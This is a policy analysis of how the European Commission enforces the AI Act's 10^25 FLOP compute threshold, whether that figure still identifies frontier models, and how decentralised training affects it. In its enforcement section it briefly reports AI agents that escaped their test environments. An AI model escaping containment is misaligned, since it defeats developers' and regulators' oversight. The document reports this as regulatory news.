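The Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these don't settle a question, it can use four formal powers:

- Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's documentation and further information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
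- Under Article 93, it can request risk mitigation or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can impose fines.

Article 91 matters most for checking a compute total. A request under it must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that replies with a false total therefore risks a fine for the reply itself.

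The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets detailed rules on evaluations and fines. A decision requesting access can cover the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. The regulation doesn't mention the training cluster or its logs. Its list of what access can cover isn't exhaustive, but access has to suit the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission will probably rely on Article 91 for training records and use the model itself to check the parameter count.

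Before choosing an outside expert, the Commission has to consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts who have worked on large training runs will often have worked for a developer recently, so this rule may narrow the choice for compute audits in particular. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The provider can see the documents cited against it, with business secrets removed. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if the provider appears to have infringed the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, so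 a doubtful compute figure wouldn't be enough on its own.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the period starts when the conduct ends, and a failure to notify probably continues for as long as the provider stays silent. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a normal limit of ten. Training records can therefore stay relevant long after a model is outdated.

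### Use of the powers up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday.

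Some requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content. In Mätzler's reading, the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which would include counting their compute.

In early November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The press is much less likely to learn of a training run that stays within its cluster.

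Published accounts of these requests mention no question about training compute, though the requests may contain more than the press has reported. There is no public sign that the Commission has challenged a declared total. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

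That would need staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official put the AI Office at 145 people, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more people. With so few staff, the AI Office could hardly audit every training run in detail, but it could check the few totals closest to the threshold.

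### Runs on several clouds or with many owners

Spreading a run over many sites hinders finding undeclared runs more than checking declared totals. If a known provider has declared a total, the Commission can ask it for the logs and invoices from every site. Checking them takes more work, but most of the evidence still exists. If nobody has declared the run, the Commission loses its strongest clue, which is one customer using a very large cluster.

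| Check | Several clouds, one developer | Hardware with many owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing estimates | Works if the developer supplies figures for every site | Tokens are usable, but data on chips and utilisation is patchy |
| Cloud records | Each company sees only its own share | Missing for privately owned machines |
| Customer identification | Needs matching across companies | Identifies some contributors, but not necessarily the organiser |
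| Cluster register | Shows the large sites | Misses small machines |
| Power monitoring | Shows each site, but not that they work together | Hardly possible for home computers |
| Benchmark results | Still available | Still available, but may suggest too little compute |
| Whistleblowers | More companies have staff who know | Many people know, but few may know the total |

If a developer divides the roughly 5.6 million H100-hours of a 10^25 FLOP run equally among five clouds, each records about 1.1 million. No single cloud's figure looks like a run above the threshold. Only someone who knows that the five customers are the same developer can add the figures up. Ansari notes that classifiers also become less accurate when training is spread across companies. Low-communication training also makes a fast network a weaker clue to a training run.

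Benchmark results don't depend on where the chips were, but they can lead a regulator to underestimate compute when training used many replicas. DiLoCo's 64-replica model performed no better than the 16-replica one, so estimating its compute from its performance would have missed about three quarters of the total.

### Public logs of contributions

An open network can make up for some of this lost evidence. Contributors who don't know each other need a shared log of who did what, especially if the network pays them. The log can list every update in every round, the data assigned to the contributor, the update's score, and whether the update entered the model. If the log is on a blockchain, its entries are also hard to change later. The regulator can read the log without a formal request, even if it can't tell who the provider is.

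If the final weights are public as well, the regulator can calculate 6 · P · D. For Covenant-72B, this gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 6.9 × 10^23 if the unused updates are included, assuming every participant did the same amount of work. Few commercial developers publish enough for outsiders to calculate such a range. The dates in a log would also show roughly when a larger run passed 10^25 FLOP.

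The weak point is that contributors may not have done the work they logged. Networks can check this in several ways, but none of them measures FLOP directly.

Covenant-72B's test measured how much an update reduced the model's error. Two contributors can receive similar scores after processing different numbers of tokens, so the scores don't show how many operations either performed.

Repeating some of the training steps on another machine comes closer to checking the amount of work. A checker who knows the starting weights, data and settings can see whether the logged steps lead to the submitted update. The results won't match exactly on different chips because of rounding, so the checker has to allow a tolerance. A regulator could repeat a random sample of the logged entries. If 5% of all entries were false, a sample of 60 would give the regulator about a 95% chance of finding at least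 one false entry. This works only if the network has kept the updates and data, and if a repeat run can reliably expose a false entry.

In reinforcement learning, checking a rollout's probabilities helps confirm which model produced the text, and therefore roughly how much compute it took to generate. The check doesn't reveal attempts the contributor discarded.

These checks also look for contributors who claim more work than they did, which matters to a network that pays for work. The Commission wants to find unreported work, and a check on logged updates can't do that. The log may omit the training behind the starting weights, synthetic data made elsewhere, or later fine-tuning by a company outside the network. It may not identify the hardware either, since one account may stand for several machines, and one owner may have several accounts.

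A well-checked log therefore gives at best a lower limit on the total. Cloud invoices give an upper limit for the hardware they cover, so a regulator with both could narrow the range considerably. A run on volunteers' own machines may have no invoices, so the regulator would have to ask the organisers about any compute not recorded in the log.

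## Whether 10^25 FLOP still singles out the most advanced models

Even a correct and verified total is useful only if exceeding 10^25 FLOP still distinguishes the most advanced models. The figure dates from the political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, when only a handful of models exceeded it. Since then, developers have trained models with far more compute and have also learned to build more capable models with less compute.

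### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It believes another 22 took less, but isn't confident of that. The list stops at models from mid-2025, so 33 is almost certainly too low for late 2026.

Developers announced four of the 33 models in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 11 in the first half of 2025. The models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

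The Act may impose additional duties on fewer models than Epoch lists. Some may never have reached the EU market, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch listed it. Epoch also lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, but if any of the three share a base model, the Commission could treat them as later stages of one model.

Epoch rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 entries. Eight have no estimate, and Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. For several others, it inferred compute from benchmark results. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size could put the true figure at 7.3 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold.

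Most figures for the period since mid-2025 are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Adding those 30 to the existing list and allowing for overlap gives 50 to 60 models above 10^25 FLOP, not counting any newer models between 10^25 and 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

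### Older models above the threshold

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That was close to the most anyone had used at the time. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold.

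In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 166, 164 and 162 on the index that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* uses to combine results from many benchmarks. None of them is on the older list of 33 models. If having high-impact capabilities means matching the most advanced models of the day, probably few or none of those 33 still have them.

However, the presumption doesn't expire when better models appear, and a provider whose arguments the Commission has rejected has no right to periodic reassessment. A text on artificialintelligenceact.eu that accompanies the safety chapter of the code of practice therefore calls on the Commission to update the threshold and provide a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption.

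*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets Article 51 as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). On this reading, the provider of an older model could contest either one. The two arguments overlap because Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A model that is no longer among the most advanced can still do the same harm as before, but that harm may no longer count as a systemic risk under the Act.

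### Capable models below the threshold

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, doubt that training compute is a sufficient or even necessary criterion for estimating risk. They expect compute to become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. Their paper is from CERRE, a think tank. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, but the authors alone are responsible for the paper's content.

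Epoch's test of its own method shows that training compute and benchmark scores were already only loosely linked among models from 2024. For each model with known compute, Epoch fitted the relationship between the two using other models, then used it to predict that model's compute from its scores.

| Model | Actual FLOP | FLOP predicted from benchmarks | Predicted ÷ actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
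| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used less training compute than the threshold but scored like a model well above it. Some of these differences are noise, and a developer can raise scores by training on material that resembles the tests. But a ratio of 4.6 is hard to explain by those two factors alone. DeepSeek-V2 has a sparse architecture, which lowers the FLOP per token.

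In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, the experts not used for a given token store knowledge without adding to the compute count for that token. Distillation lets a small model benefit from a teacher whose training compute the Commission leaves out of the count. Better data makes a model more capable for the same training compute, and filtering the data may take very little compute.

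The largest developers can use these methods too. If a technique lets everyone do twice as much with each FLOP, the developer with the most compute is still ahead, and a smaller competitor reaches the level the leaders were at some time ago. Efficient models below the threshold are therefore a bigger problem for a regulator concerned with particular dangerous capabilities than for one that only wants to identify the leaders. They also become a problem for the second regulator if one developer finds a much better method and keeps it secret.

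### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

The count includes reinforcement learning, both the parameter updates and the private rollouts, so expanding this stage moves a developer closer to 10^25. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning may not add the same capability as a FLOP of pre-training. The regularities that justify a compute threshold come mostly from pre-training, where more computation lowers prediction error across all kinds of text. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming, and its results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Two models trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore differ a lot in capability if one developer used half of it for reinforcement learning and the other almost none.

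Compute used to run a model is a larger gap because the training total excludes it. Reasoning models generate long intermediate steps before answering, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they generate more. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to produce 1,000 tokens and about 10^16 to produce 50,000. A billion 50,000-token answers would therefore take about 10^25 FLOP, as much as the threshold.

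Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened for these reasons. Epoch doesn't try to infer the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because the relationship between the two may be different for these models. The capacity for this kind of use is also growing quickly. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole.

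*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the AI Act nor the revoked US executive order attaches any duty to compute at the time of use. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways for a developer to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists;
- reusing components of other models;
- expanding an existing model;
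- spending unusually large amounts of compute on each answer.

The Commission's rules already reduce the benefit of reuse and expansion, because a developer has to count the compute used to produce any weights it takes over. They have no similar requirement for the last method.

It also complicates the capability test behind the threshold. A provider could contest the presumption with benchmark results from short answers, although customers who pay for longer ones would get a much more capable system. The Commission would have to ask how many tokens the model used in each test and compare it with other models that used a similar number.

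Training compute is still a useful measure. Long reasoning helps a strong base model at least as much as a weak one in most cases, and the training that teaches models to reason well counts toward the total. Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best available indicator before deployment, because the alternatives are harder to measure in advance and verify from outside. A total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is still good evidence that a developer was trying to build a leading model, though a difference as small as that between 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP now tells us very little about which model is more advanced.

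### Whether the threshold should go up or down

Models need less compute each year to reach a given capability, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. One argument for raising it is that regulators have limited capacity. Erben and colleagues add that society may adapt to a capability, for example by using other AI models for defence, which would also support a higher threshold.

These arguments depend on what the threshold is for. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year (an invented rate) and the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year. After three years, a threshold meant to track the original capability would have to fall from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. One meant to keep the same ratio to the largest runs would have to rise to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher.

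The Act mostly supports the second aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. The European Commission's published answers on general-purpose models also describe updating the threshold as a way to keep singling those models out. Article 51(3) is less clear, since it gives both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, while better hardware lets more developers afford to train with 10^25 FLOP.

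#### The case for 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that 10^25 covers too many, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. The AI Office's staffing makes this a practical concern. It had 38 people working on AI safety in 2026, and at that staffing level, Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 would mean about three to eight models per person. Providers carry out most of the evaluations themselves, but AI Office staff still have to read them.

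Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, 25 have a compute estimate. The next table shows how many of those 25 would remain if the threshold were higher.

| Threshold | Models at or above it |
| --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | 25 |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's estimated compute | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have been rather strict in mid-2025. By Epoch's estimates, it would have covered Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 but not GPT-4.5, which used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. By early 2027, Epoch's median projection is 30 models above 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the study's target. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it would take about 17 months to offset a tenfold increase in the threshold.

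The study's proposal to review the threshold twice a year is therefore more important than the number itself. Each review would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and the evidence on algorithmic efficiency. The study says that good evidence on efficiency is prohibitively expensive to collect, because isolating the effect of each technique requires training many models. It asks whether the authorities could fund some of these experiments.

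#### Linking the threshold to the largest runs

Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold that updates automatically, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. This would keep the number of models above the threshold fairly stable. In Epoch's median scenario, 235 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only 11 models that year exceed a tenth of the largest run's compute.

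A threshold tied to the largest training run is hard to apply because a provider has to know the threshold before it starts training, and the largest run may be a competitor's secret. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known run more than a year later, probably more because developers didn't disclose larger runs than because there were none. A single enormous run could also raise the threshold enough to immediately release every other developer from the additional duties. Basing the threshold on the trend across many leading models, which the study mentions as a more robust option, would reduce both problems.

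A threshold based on rank would have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was in the top 10 by training compute when it came out. That works well for research, but a provider would need to know everyone else's training compute to apply it.

As Ansari points out, Article 51(3) contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, so each change would need its own delegated act. Frequent changes would also make it harder for developers to plan training runs months ahead.

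### What the Commission has done about the figure

In February 2026, the Commission ranked its planned secondary legislation under the AI Act in an internal document. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) by Bertuzzi, a journalist at the news service MLex. He wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

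The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when enforcement began in August 2026. Between then and December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act under Article 51(3), held a public consultation on the threshold or revised its guidelines. A provider planning a training run should use 10^25 and check for a delegated act before the run starts.

### Designation as a way to cover smaller models

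The Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Only one of those criteria concerns compute, so designation should hold up better than the compute-based presumption as training methods change.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a model that generates proteins. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The paper relies partly on the model's type of input and output, and Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant type. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which could be difficult because the indicative criterion in its guidelines covers only models that generate language, images or video.

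Raising the threshold to 10^26 would make designation much more important, since the Commission would need it to cover any dangerous model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, from the same internal document, that the Commission gave the criteria for designating models a lower priority in 2026. It is unclear whether that ruled out adopting them during the year. The Commission can already designate a model under the current Annex XIII, but providers have little indication of how it would weigh, say, a high benchmark score against a small number of users.

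There was no confirmed designation by December 2026, although one secondary website claims that the Commission made one in May. Readers can check any such claim against the list of models with systemic risk, which Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

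## Whether decentralised training weakens the threshold

Spreading a training run over many sites or owners doesn't lower the model's total training compute under the AI Act. It could still weaken the threshold if people without a large data centre could train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission could neither find the run nor hold anyone responsible for it. How serious this is depends on how large such runs can get, how capable the resulting models are, and who controls the training.

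### Thresholds for models and thresholds for clusters

Article 51(2) sets a threshold for models. If a rule applies to computing clusters instead, a developer can avoid it by using several clusters that are each too small for the rule to cover.

The revoked US order of 2023, Executive Order 14110, had both kinds of rule. Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), contains three tests:

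| Provision | Condition | Depends on a cluster? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2(b)(i), on models | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences | No |
| 4.2(b)(ii), on clusters | Machines in a single data centre, with networking above 100 Gbit/s and a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second | Yes |
| 4.2(c)(iii), on foreign customers of US cloud companies | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the conditions in 4.2(b)(ii) | Yes |

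The general test for models did not require training to take place in a single data centre. A US company that used 2 × 10^26 operations across ten sites would have had to report the model, even if it didn't have to report any of the clusters. Commentators have sometimes confused this test with the one for foreign customers of cloud companies. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, writes that the 10^26 threshold applied only to training in a single data centre of that size, which is true only of the test for those customers.

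The cluster test was easy to avoid. Four sites with 30,000 H100 chips each would individually have been well below 10^20 operations per second, but together they could have performed 10^26 operations in about 24 days at 40% utilisation. The networking condition might also have let a developer avoid the test within a single data centre. Low-communication training can work over links of a few Gbit/s, so the developer could have slowed the connection between two halves of the data centre and argued that they were separate, smaller clusters.

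California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI enacted in September 2025, has only a model-based threshold. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. As in the EU, the location of the chips is irrelevant.

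SB 53 is less strict than the AI Act with small organisations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. A start-up that organised a decentralised run of that size would probably have only these duties, whereas the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk don't depend on revenue.

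The Californian law also defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power. In a network without an organiser, each contributor uses only a small part of that amount, so perhaps nobody fits the definition. Applying the threshold to the model prevents developers from splitting the count, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for the model, and this is also the main legal gap in the EU.

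### When a decentralised run could reach 10^25 FLOP

The compute used by the largest decentralised projects has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If that rate continued, and the largest centralised runs kept growing fivefold a year, decentralised runs would catch up around mid-2031. They would reach the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP much sooner.

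Epoch AI doesn't give a date for reaching it, but its figures imply one. The next table compares Epoch AI's 20-fold growth rate with a fivefold rate, the same as for centralised training.

| Starting point | 10^25 at 20-fold growth a year | 10^25 at fivefold growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2025, the top of Epoch's range for existing runs | December 2026 | Autumn 2027 |
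| 4.8 × 10^23 in March 2026, when Covenant-72B came out | March 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 4.8 × 10^23 in December 2026, if there has been no larger run since | December 2027 | Late 2028 |

The runs published in 2026 make the earliest dates unlikely. Covenant-72B used only about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, which was already on Epoch's list in 2025. At 20-fold annual growth, the record should have reached about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, but no run of that size appears to have been completed.

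BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on a blockchain company's blog, describes plans for a trillion-parameter model on the network that trained Covenant-72B. There is no sign of a finished model yet, and the parameter count alone doesn't determine the training compute. Training on 1.7 trillion tokens would reach 10^25 FLOP if all the parameters were active, but with 50 billion active parameters it would take about 33 trillion tokens.

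#### The size of the network

Epoch AI put the effective speed of the Covenant network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that speed, pre-training Covenant-72B would have taken six days, which doesn't fit the settings that Lidin and colleagues published. Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step and took 30 steps per round, or 11.8 million tokens per round. With about 17 contributing participants and rounds of around 21 minutes, the network averaged roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the run would have taken about 80 days.

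At this lower speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take more than four and a half years. Finishing in 100 days would require about 290 participants, each with eight B200 chips. *Agora* gives Pluralis-8B's peak speed as 171,500 tokens per second, at which 10^25 FLOP would take about 36 years.

The 290 participants would need around 2,300 chips, far less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing capacity, which Epoch estimated at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Money isn't an obvious obstacle either. On the earlier estimate, the chip time for 10^25 FLOP would cost about $11 million, and Kryś and colleagues report that the leading start-ups in the field had raised around $145 million by mid-2025. It would be harder to persuade hundreds of owners to commit such expensive machines for months when they could rent them out to someone else.

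#### Folding@home and Bitcoin as upper limits

To estimate how far these networks could grow, Epoch AI looks at two older ones. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the threshold. But Kryś and colleagues warn that such figures don't translate directly to AI training, a very different workload. At 40% of Folding@home's peak speed, training would use 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, just below the threshold.

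Bitcoin's mining hardware can't train AI models, so the network can be compared with AI training only by the value of its infrastructure. Epoch puts that value at $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could perform a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin is a useful precedent for how much hardware people will buy if a network pays them, but its miners never had to compete with data centres that did the same work more efficiently.

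From these cases, Epoch concludes that decentralised runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than they did in 2025, and that the current growth rate could last three to six years. These conclusions are inconsistent, because at 20-fold growth a year, compute would increase 50-fold in about 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in about 2.8. Either growth will slow soon, or decentralised runs will reach even the higher limit by late 2028. Both limits are above 10^25 FLOP, though, so Epoch's analysis suggests that a decentralised run can cross the threshold without ever catching the leading developers.

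*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also finds that large runs on dispersed hardware are feasible but cost more than centralised ones.

### Why the resulting model may be weaker

When many replicas train separately between exchanges, each FLOP tends to improve the model less. Using experiments by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one replica to eight has the same effect as dividing training compute by 1.5. This is a larger loss than the 23% calculated earlier for eight replicas, partly because Epoch's baseline is a single DiLoCo replica rather than ordinary training.

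Epoch then assumes that every further eightfold increase in replicas has the same effect. The next table applies that assumption to a run of exactly 10^25 FLOP.

| Replicas | Loss of efficiency | Centralised compute for a similar model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Factor of 1.5 | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 17, as in an average Covenant-72B round | Factor of 1.7 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 290 | Factor of 3.0 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
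| 10,000 | Factor of 6.0 | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

Only the first row is within the range of the experiments, and Epoch calls the extrapolation naive. Results from Covenant-72B suggest that the loss can be smaller. Lidin and colleagues compare it with LLM360 K2, a centrally trained model with 65 billion parameters that used about 15% more compute. Covenant-72B scored higher on three of seven benchmarks, including MMLU (67.1% against 65.5%), and lower on the other four. If decentralised training had made its compute 1.7 times less effective, it should have performed like a centralised model trained with about half of K2's compute. However, the two models were trained on different data, which could hide a loss of that size.

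A decentralised run also has less compute, and model design and data improve from year to year. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have been pleasant to use in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

The AI Act makes no allowance for inefficiency, so a decentralised run triggers the presumption with a less capable model than a centralised run would. A network of 290 replicas could cross 10^25 FLOP training a model that a single data centre could have trained with a third of the compute. The model's provider would probably have a good case for contesting the presumption.

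### Splitting a run to hide it

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, expects decentralised training to make compute thresholds much less useful. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he considers rules that require data centres to identify customers who use enough compute to train a large model. He argues that anyone who wants to avoid such a rule can see from the rule itself how to do it, by dividing the run into parts that stay below the threshold at each facility. Three or four parts might be enough.

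Ball uses "decentralised" for any training across several data centres, including by a single company. He isn't very worried about the leading developers hiding their runs, and considers training on millions of personal devices unlikely. He also lists open questions, such as whether a run can span data centres with different owners or different types of hardware. The Covenant-72B run has since shown that training can span different owners, and the Pluralis-8B run that it can span different types of hardware, although both runs were far below 10^25 FLOP. Ball predicted that the technique would improve because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers short of chips all benefit from it.

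His example shows a weakness in rules that set a threshold for each customer or facility, but it does not apply in the same way to Article 51(2). A developer that splits its training run, does not report it and releases the model in the EU has broken the law, whereas it might not have broken a rule that applied to each cluster. The risk for the EU is therefore that developers conceal their compute, which they would have to do while openly selling the model to European customers.

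Kryś and colleagues make a similar argument about what they call compute structuring, named after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. They suggest that cloud companies could detect it by monitoring how much data a cluster exchanges and with which addresses. But developers could disguise the pattern by delaying some exchanges. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try.

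The main reply is that few organisations have enough chips to train a frontier model, even across several locations. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute, so governments can monitor chip purchases and ask cloud companies about their largest customers. They add that if a frontier run were divided, each site would still be large and would require fibre-optic connections that are hard to build in secret.

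This reply is convincing for the largest runs, which may need gigawatts of power, but much less so for runs of 10^25 FLOP, which a few thousand rented chips can complete within months. Many more than a dozen companies could supply those chips, and low-communication training doesn't need new fibre. The EU threshold is now so far below the largest runs that we can no longer infer who can cross it from arguments about who can train a frontier model.

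Ansari considers Mueller's position the most sceptical in the debate. Mueller calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would take unrealistic control over computing in general. That would be true of a rule meant to prevent every possible run, but the AI Act covers only models on the EU market, and most of their providers want customers, investors and a public reputation. However, Ansari also warns that if distributed training continues to scale, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically.

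### Proliferation and shutting down a run

Decentralised projects are usually open about their training runs, so concealment is less of a concern for them. Kryś and colleagues also worry about projects that anyone can join. They expect decentralised training, like distillation and better algorithms, to help spread advanced capabilities, and think this effect would matter most if companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so.

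They expect large amounts of compute to remain important despite this. The biggest companies can adopt any technique that works in a decentralised network, and the fast memory in advanced chips is too expensive for most other groups. This is why Kryś and colleagues still consider export controls on chips useful. The same reasons help explain why an open network may cross 10^25 FLOP but remain far behind the leaders. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect, which trained INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 with outside contributors, trained its larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

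#### Reinforcement learning on published weights

Post-training may be a more realistic way for decentralised groups to get around the threshold than pre-training a model from scratch. Transformer names reinforcement learning as the main reason its reassuring conclusion might not last, because this kind of training needs less communication. More than 800 machines took part in INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI reports that generating rollouts used four times as much compute as the training itself.

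At this ratio, the Commission's one-third rule could leave most of a network's compute uncounted. Suppose the network starts from a published model that was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and has no systemic risk. For such a model, only parameter updates count when deciding whether the modifier becomes a provider. The network could use just under 3 × 10^24 FLOP for updates and almost 1.2 × 10^25 for rollouts without meeting the criterion. The new model's total training compute, including the original model's, would be nearly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would be unclear whether anyone had to notify the Commission.

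A company with one data centre could use the same gap, so the problem is in the rule, not decentralised training. But the gap is more useful to an open network, because volunteers who can't exchange gradients quickly enough for pre-training can still generate rollouts.

#### Stopping a run

Governments may want to stop a dangerous model from being trained or used. Kryś and colleagues point out that even an open-weight model normally needs specialised chips in large data centres to run at scale, so authorities can intervene at those data centres. A fully peer-to-peer network, in which participants' computers coordinate directly without a central server, could remove that option for both training and use.

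The training of Pluralis-8B suggests that it would be hard to stop such a run by removing participants. Around step 40,000, a large group of contributors' machines left the run at the same time. According to *Agora*, this briefly disturbed the training error, which then recovered without intervention. A court order against a few contributors would probably have had no more effect.

Existing networks are easier to stop than this suggests, because each still has some central control. Covenant-72B depended on its validator, and participants stored their updates with a single company, Cloudflare. An authority could have ended the run by approaching the organisers, the validator's operator or Cloudflare, but participants would have kept the copies of the model they already had.

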